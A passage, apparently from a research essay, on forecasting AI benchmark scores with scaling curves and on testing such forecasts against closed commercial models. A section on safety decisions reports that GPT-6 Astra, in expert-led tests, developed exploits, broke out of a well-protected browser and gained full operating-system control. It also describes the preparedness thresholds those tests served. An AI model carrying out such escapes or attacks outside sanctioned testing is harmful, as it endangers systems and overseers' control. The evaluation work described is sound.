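| Separate curves for groups of questions | 1.55 points | 2.68 points |
| One curve from compute to accuracy | 3.10 points | 6.00 points |
| One curve from compute to the success rate over 100 attempts | 5.02 points | 8.80 points |
| Two steps, through the loss | 5.29 points | 9.39 points |

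The third method applies a variant of OpenAI's approach to whole benchmarks instead of selected problems. Its larger errors suggest that selecting problems made OpenAI's forecast more accurate.

The 1.55-point average is probably optimistic, because Xu and colleagues tried five ways of grouping the questions and compared their errors on the same 70B model. The other four had average errors of about 2.5 to 3.4 points. A fairer test is their forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters, which reused the groups from the dense models. Its average error over seven benchmarks was 3.11 points, and its error on MBPP, a set of programming problems, was 8.11 points. The average error of a single curve based on compute was only slightly worse, at 3.95 points.

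Xu and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on pretraining loss. On C-Eval, the Chinese exam, their smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same loss. On GSM8K, models trained with a constant learning rate outscored models at the same loss whose learning rate had decayed. These results conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes score about the same at equal loss, even though Xu and colleagues trained all their models on the same data mixture.

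The other examples are less complete. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), by the Ling team at Inclusion AI, describes a standard set of five experiments that the team calls a wind tunnel. The models have 500 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted rules determine their shape, training tokens, learning rate and batch size. The team says the experiments let it predict the final training loss to within 0.01. If the loss is in nats, a difference of 0.01 is roughly what 25% more compute would produce for models around 10²³ FLOP, according to the loss law used earlier.

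The Ling team extrapolated results from the wind tunnel a hundredfold to decide which design changes to include in Ling-1T, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Choosing between two designs is easier than predicting a score, because the better design still ranks higher if both forecasts are too low by the same amount.

Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models while developing Muse Spark, a commercial model released in April 2026. It found that the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model, to reach the same capabilities. This is a claim about efficiency, and Meta didn't publish a predicted benchmark score for Muse Spark to compare with the actual one. Meta also calls the model the first step on its "scaling ladder", using the term for a series of releases.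 According to the description reported by Fortune (2026), each generation validates the last before the company trains larger models.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple published errors for individual benchmarks, but the models whose scores they predicted were research models. Developers may well make many more forecasts than they publish, since competitors would learn what to expect from an unreleased model if its predicted score were public.

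### Forecasting the base model and the product

These forecasts predict the results of pretraining. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model and the version trained on human feedback had about the same average score on multiple-choice exams, so a good forecast for the base model would also have been good for the product on those exams. A recent model could differ much more from its base on a test of reasoning or tool use.

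Even a late stage of pretraining can break the link between small and large models. Meta tried adding the training sets of GSM8K and MATH to the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero. The 8B model's scores on the corresponding validation sets rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, while the 405B model's barely changed. A curve fitted on small models that had this extra stage would have overestimated the large one. (Meta left these training sets out of the final recipe.)

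Meta forecast the performance of Llama 3 405B using separate small models trained for that purpose. Outsiders who fit a curve to the released 8B and 70B models don't have such clean data, because Meta trained those models for much longer than was compute-optimal and used the 405B model to improve them during post-training.

Meta reports that Muse Spark's scores on tasks held out from reinforcement learning rose smoothly during that training. But the training also penalised long reasoning, which caused a sudden change on AIME problems. The model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later used more tokens again to improve further. A forecast of accuracy might still hold through such a change, but a forecast of the cost per answer probably wouldn't.

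Meta offers a mode in which several agents reason in parallel, and reports that this mode scores 58% on Humanity's Last Exam. To forecast that score from small pretraining runs, a developer would also have to predict the gains from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the extra agents. None of the forecasts above covers all three.

### Safety decisions rely on testing the trained model

A forecast would be most useful for dangerous capabilities, because a developer could put protections in place before the model exists. In public, at least, developers have mostly justified their decisions about protections with tests of the trained model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026.

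Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

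OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, which it hadn't yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

After more testing, the company designated Astra Critical on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a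 well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the release date as 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

OpenAI may have had an internal forecast of Astra's abilities. The reasons it gave for both decisions, however, were test results and expert judgement.

Those tests would be hard to replace with a curve. "Many well-protected real systems" isn't a score with a floor and a ceiling, and a benchmark on which the model gets 100% can't measure how far the model's abilities extend beyond it. The result also depends on the model's tools and permissions. OpenAI's published benchmark results for Astra were for a version with special access for security work, which most users don't get.

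Testing comes late. By August, OpenAI already had a model that might be Critical and had to tighten security around it. Even an uncertain forecast could have helped it prepare. Suppose a developer wants its strictest controls in place for any model that would score at least 50% on some test of cyberattacks, and the forecast for its next model is 30%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 56%. The model will probably score below 50%, but it might not, so the developer should have the controls ready before training starts. Even if the interval ended at 35%, the developer would still need to test the finished model, because post-training or better tools could add abilities that the small models never showed.

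## Testing outsiders' curves on closed commercial models

An outsider who wants to apply an emergence curve to a commercial model needs a value for the horizontal axis, and developers rarely publish one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public table of AI models, gives compute estimates for some closed models up to 2025. It gives none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in 2026, and other closed frontier models from that year seem to have no public estimates. Outsiders have tried four substitutes: a model's scores on other benchmarks, rough compute estimates for older models, the release date, and the number of obscure facts a model can recall.

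### Compute no longer ranks the models

Even a good compute estimate may not help much in testing a curve. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that, excluding experiments before the final training run, GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Each earlier GPT generation had used around 100 times as much compute as the one before.

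It attributes this to post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers put 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training. Then they learned to train models to reason at length, which gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks.

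On the made-up four-option test from the first section, post-training that cuts the compute needed tenfold moves the midpoint from 10²³ to 10²² FLOP. A model with 10²³ FLOP and the new post-training then scores 87%, while one with three times the compute and the old post-training scores about 77%. A curve fitted on the older models would predict 57.5% for the first model and so wrongly rank it below the second. If a researcher fits one curve to both kinds of model, the slope will be too shallow or even negative, although pretraining compute helps as much as before.

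Something like this may have happened with coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch AI's table shows the same problem across developers. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

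| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 142.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
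| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 apparently used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but doesn't score higher. Their index values are too close to say which model is better, but if scores followed a compute curve, a sevenfold difference in compute ought to produce a visible gap.

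Which compute to count is also becoming less clear. In the $22 million example, post-training is 9% of the total, and another tenfold increase would make it as large as pretraining. A developer may use a big model to write training text for a small one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the big model's compute should count towards the small one's.

### Benchmark scores in place of compute

Observational scaling laws predict a new score from a model's scores on standard benchmarks, so they don't require its training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* tests them on closed models with AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model takes actions over many rounds. The laws are used to predict a model's weighted average score across the AgentBench tasks and its average success rate on AgentBoard.

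The models are post-trained and include both open models, such as Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, and closed ones. Ruan and colleagues recalculated the components for these models from seven benchmarks and found them much like those of the base models. Because they had no compute figures to split the models by, they held out the 10% with the best agent scores and tried to predict those scores. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

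The forecasts were accurate, even though every model in the fit scored more than 10% below the held-out models. HumanEval, a code-writing test, had a large weight in both fits. That makes more sense than some of the weights in the arithmetic formulas, since many agent tasks involve writing commands or code.

Choosing the test models by their agent scores makes the test slightly harder, if anything, because models that got lucky on AgentBench are more likely to end up in the top 10%, and a curve can't predict that luck. But the test has only three forecasts, two of them for the same model, and the researchers already knew the results. The base-model results were so convincing because of preregistered checks on later releases, but those checks covered open models.

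The method also works less well on stronger models because the standard benchmarks have ceilings. Once a model is near the top of all of them, its components barely change as it improves further. Suppose two models score 96% and 97% on every benchmark in the fit, but one is twice as good as the other at long agent tasks. The components would hardly separate them, and a point of measurement error could reverse their order. To apply the 2024 result to a 2026 release, someone would have to rebuild the components from harder benchmarks and refit the law.

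### Estimated compute

Zhang and colleagues fitted a capability boundary to closed models as well as open-weight ones. They used scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science test, for closed models with public compute figures, most of which were outside estimates. A sigmoid described the boundary about as well as a more flexible curve did.

They fitted this boundary to the closed models themselves rather than to the open ones. So the result supports the S shape, but it doesn't show that an open-model curve can predict a closed model's score. To test that, they would have had to read the open-model boundary's value at each closed model's compute and check whether about 2% of the closed models scored above it.

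On two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME, the same exercise showed no gain from compute. This agrees with the results for open models, where the mathematics boundary kept moving as post-training improved. A forecaster who knew a closed model's exact compute would still learn little about its mathematics score.

One blog post, tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, applies a curve fitted on an open family of models to a closed one. The open family is the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which have 1 to 405 billion parameters. The post fits the relation between their pretraining compute and benchmark scores, then uses it to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 performed on or above the trend.

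Predicting the gain rather than the score is sensible, because GPT and Llama models then don't have to start from the same level. Suppose GPT-4 scores 40% on some test and the logit of the Llama scores rises by 1.5 for every tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, its forecast score is 75%. This method still assumes that both families improve at the same rate, and Llama 2 and Code Llama didn't on MMLU.

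The bigger problem is that GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are almost two years apart, whereas the Llama models came out within eight months, a period in which tmychow reasonably assumes that Meta's methods improved little. If better data and methods over those two years had the same effect as another threefold increase in compute, the forecast in the example rises to 86%. A score of 80% would then be below the trend, although it is above the trend without this adjustment. Because the comparison uses a single pair of models, it is weak evidence that more pretraining still improves performance and hardly any evidence that Llama curves can predict GPT scores.

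### Release date

Unlike compute, the release date of every commercial model is public. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used it to forecast agent scores for early 2026. Their curve has two steps:

$$z = c\,t + d, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(e z + f)}}$$

Here t is the release date and z is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The parameters c, d, e and f are fitted (e isn't the base of the exponential). The team fitted the straight line only on frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten, and the sigmoid on all models.

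Before forecasting, they compared six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the models into four groups by date, fitted each method on the earlier groups and predicted the frontier models in the next one. These are the root-mean-square errors over six benchmarks:

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
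| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| First principal component of benchmark scores | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date gave better predictions than compute in both two-step versions. The date probably captures better methods as well as more compute. But the test has few frontier models, and some of its forecast periods are only two months long, so it shows little about forecasts a year ahead. The team chose the Elo version for the real forecast because nearly every closed model has a rating.

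Pimpale and colleagues then made a low and a high forecast for each of two benchmarks. The low forecast assumes a simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The high forecast also uses the best results on public leaderboards, which often come from harnesses that suit one benchmark and use more computation per problem. For January 2026, they predicted 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They also predicted a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts.

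The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was far too low. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% using only a command line and a file editor. The low forecast rises from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028, so it doesn't reach 77% until about the start of 2027, more than a year after the real result. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen because their data came almost entirely from models that didn't reason at length before acting.

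The high forecast was closer. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 6 points below the 87% forecast for January. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the gap. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that fixed every bug correctly might therefore score only about 84%, but the forecast assumed a ceiling of 100%. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

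Checking the other two forecasts fairly would require the same harness and number of attempts per task, but published scores often differ in both. The RE-Bench forecast would be hard to prove wrong in any case, because its 95% interval for the date when agents match the experts runs from August 2025 to May 2033.

A date curve also predicts the same result for any two models released on the same day, and it keeps rising even if developers slow down. It is most useful as a baseline for comparing other methods.

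### Inferring size from what a model remembers

A model can sometimes reason its way to the answer to a science question, but it can't work out the year in which an obscure museum opened. It has to have stored it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses this to estimate the size of closed models. The test has 1,311 usable questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding years of institutions and the research areas of little-known computer scientists. For 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of right answers, A, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size:

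$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = 10^{(A-\beta)/\alpha}$$

The fitted curve is accuracy = α log₁₀(N) + β, where N is the number of parameters in billions. α is 0.159, so accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points when a model is ten times larger. The published estimates imply that β is about 0.242. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to an estimated 4.7 trillion parameters.

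Li's method assumes that a model needs a minimum number of parameters to store a given number of facts, at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But the test answers alone don't give a useful minimum. If each answer takes 9 bits, about what a founding year needs, all 1,311 would fit in about 6,000 parameters. The size estimate comes entirely from the line fitted to the open models, so this method also applies a curve from open models to closed ones.

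Li tested the line by leaving out one open model at a time and estimating its size from the rest. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of 3. The 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Li warns that the real uncertainty is wider for estimates above about 1 trillion, because the line was fitted on only two open models in that range, and neither has more than 1.6 trillion.

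These error figures are probably optimistic for closed models. When one model is left out, other models from the same developer stay in, but a developer that releases no open models would have none to include. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once would be a fairer test. Li also removed open models that refuse too many questions or that post-training had damaged, and nobody can tell which closed models belong in those groups.

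*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar line on 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, but the Llama models were consistently above it and the Gemma and Qwen models below. The line will therefore overestimate the size of a developer's models if they remember more than average for their size.

Li's estimates can be checked on at least one closed model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI describes as having about a trillion parameters. Li's estimate is 606 billion, with an interval of 189 billion to 1.9 trillion that contains the right value. The estimate is too low, as expected if Qwen models are below the line.

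The curves can also be checked without secret information, by turning on a model's reasoning mode. This adds no parameters, so the estimated size shouldn't change. On average it changes little, since reasoning adds 2.3 points and each point changes the estimate by about 16%. But for some models the estimate changes much more. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, which multiplies its estimated size by 12, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.0 points, which divides its estimated size by about 5.

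Refusals cause a similar problem. When the models answer without reasoning, the estimated sizes of four successive Claude Opus models are 892 billion parameters (4.5), 1.3 trillion (4.6), 538 billion (4.7) and 236 billion (4.8). The later models more often decline to answer when unsure, which counts the same as a wrong answer, so Li doesn't think the models shrank. Li calls such estimates lower bounds, but the method can also overestimate. It gave about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, an open model with 70 billion.

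Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses how well models reproduce popular texts to test which of two models is larger and to estimate parameter counts. On open models, both methods gave reliable lower bounds. On closed models, the results matched the size order within developers' own product ranges. That is a sensible check when the true sizes are secret, but a lower bound on size can at best give a lower bound on the forecast.

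Even if the size estimate is right to within a factor of 3.2, it is an estimate of total parameters, which predicted recall better than active parameters did in mixture-of-experts models. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens. If an outsider can guess the share of active parameters and the number of tokens to within a factor of 2 each, the combined 90% interval for compute is a factor of about 4.6 either way. For a model at the midpoint of the made-up test, the forecast then ranges from 33% to 82%, even if the emergence curve is perfect. Recall can show that one model is probably much bigger than another, but it can't be used to estimate compute precisely enough for a useful forecast.

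Even knowing a commercial model's exact size wouldn't be enough to predict its score. Li also compared the scores that developers publish for models of equal size but different age. They rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. A GPQA curve fitted against size would therefore be about 24 points too low for models released a year later. Zhang and colleagues found the GPQA boundary for open models much more stable. The two results may not conflict, because they cover different periods and different models. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison ended in March 2025 and tracked the top 2% of models at each level of compute, while Li's data continue into 2026 and follow the average. Still, a GPQA curve may not stay valid for a year.

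### Public and private tests

A curve can also fail because the scores of open and closed models aren't comparable. A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks measured how many months after a closed model first passed a given score, such as 50%, an open model did the same. The best open models were about 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the average lag since January 2026 is four months.

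The likely reason is that developers of open models train more on public questions or very similar tasks. Part of the difference could also arise because people who run private tests often access open models through third-party services, which may run them slightly worse. All the reasoning benchmarks are in the private group, so the subject matter could also explain part of the difference. Several of the private benchmarks aren't completely private.

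If the difference is real, it biases the observational method. Suppose open models that score 60% on public benchmarks typically score 40% on a private test, while closed models with the same public scores get 50%. A curve fitted on open models would predict 40% for the next closed model with those public scores, which is 10 points too low. Testing the curve on held-out open models wouldn't reveal the bias. A forecaster predicting closed models should include some of them in the fit, or at least measure the gap on a test run on both groups.

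### The same model in two harnesses

The choice of harness can matter more than any of this. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% in a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI for managing the model's context.

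For comparison, going from 62.7% to even 99% takes 23 times the compute on a logistic curve with a slope of 3, a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. A forecast of 65% would have been very accurate for one harness but far off for the other, although the weights were the same.

Pimpale and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. At the rate of progress in their low forecast, new models would take about 14 months to improve by that much.

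Both scores can be right, because they measure different things. The standard harness is better for comparing models and fitting a curve. Someone who wants to know what a customer or an attacker could do with the model needs the best harness, and a curve fitted on standard scores will underestimate that. The gain from a better harness is hard to correct for in advance because it depends on the model and on how much work people have put into the harness. On Cybench, the low and high forecasts were only 11 points apart, probably because fewer people had tried to improve its harnesses.

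### How to run a fair test

None of these studies fitted a curve on open models and then tested it, unchanged, on a series of closed models released later. Such a test wouldn't take much compute, because the closed models already exist and the open ones are free to download.

The forecaster should publish the fitted formula, including all its parameters, before the target models come out, as Ruan and colleagues did for open models. The formula has to include the rule for placing a new model on the horizontal axis. If the axis is estimated compute, the forecaster should name the source of the estimates and say how models without one will be handled. If it is benchmark scores, someone must run those benchmarks and record the forecast before anyone runs the target test. The forecaster should also state in advance which releases count, for example every general-purpose model from five named developers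 over the next year. Otherwise it's too easy to drop models that don't fit the forecast.

The next step is to fix the dated version of the model, its reasoning setting, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the token limit. A model's name isn't enough, even for open models. Li cites a 2025 test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave outputs that differed from those from Meta's original weights. Every model in the fit should run in the same harness as the targets. If the best available harness matters too, it needs its own curve and forecast. The target questions should be private, and ideally new.

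Each forecast needs an interval that includes the uncertainty about the model's position on the axis, which is usually the largest part. To stop forecasters from making their intervals so wide that they can't fail, the test can use a standard penalty that rewards narrow ones. For a 90% interval from l to u and an actual score of y, it is

$$\text{penalty} = (u-l) + 20 \times (\text{distance of } y \text{ outside the interval})$$

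and lower is better. The factor of 20 is 2 divided by the 10% of results that should fall outside.

The same penalty can be used to compare the curve with a simple baseline. Two good baselines are the previous model's score plus the developer's usual gain between releases, and a line fitted to the best scores so far against release date. Suppose the curve gives an interval of 45% to 85% and the baseline gives 58% to 74%. If the new model scores 72%, the penalties are 40 for the curve and 16 for the baseline, so the curve added nothing. If it scores 80%, the curve's penalty is still 40, but the baseline's is 16 + 20 × 6 = 136. An emergence curve should be most valuable in the second case, when a skill improves much faster than its recent trend.

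The test also needs enough releases. With ten independent results, a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain only 70% of the scores would still get eight or more right 38% of the time. Releases from one developer share data and methods, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent results. Evaluators should therefore score the forecasts for each developer separately as well as together, and continue the test until it includes some skills on which models scored near the floor when the forecaster froze the curve. Without those, even a perfect record would show only that the curve can predict scores on skills that had already emerged.
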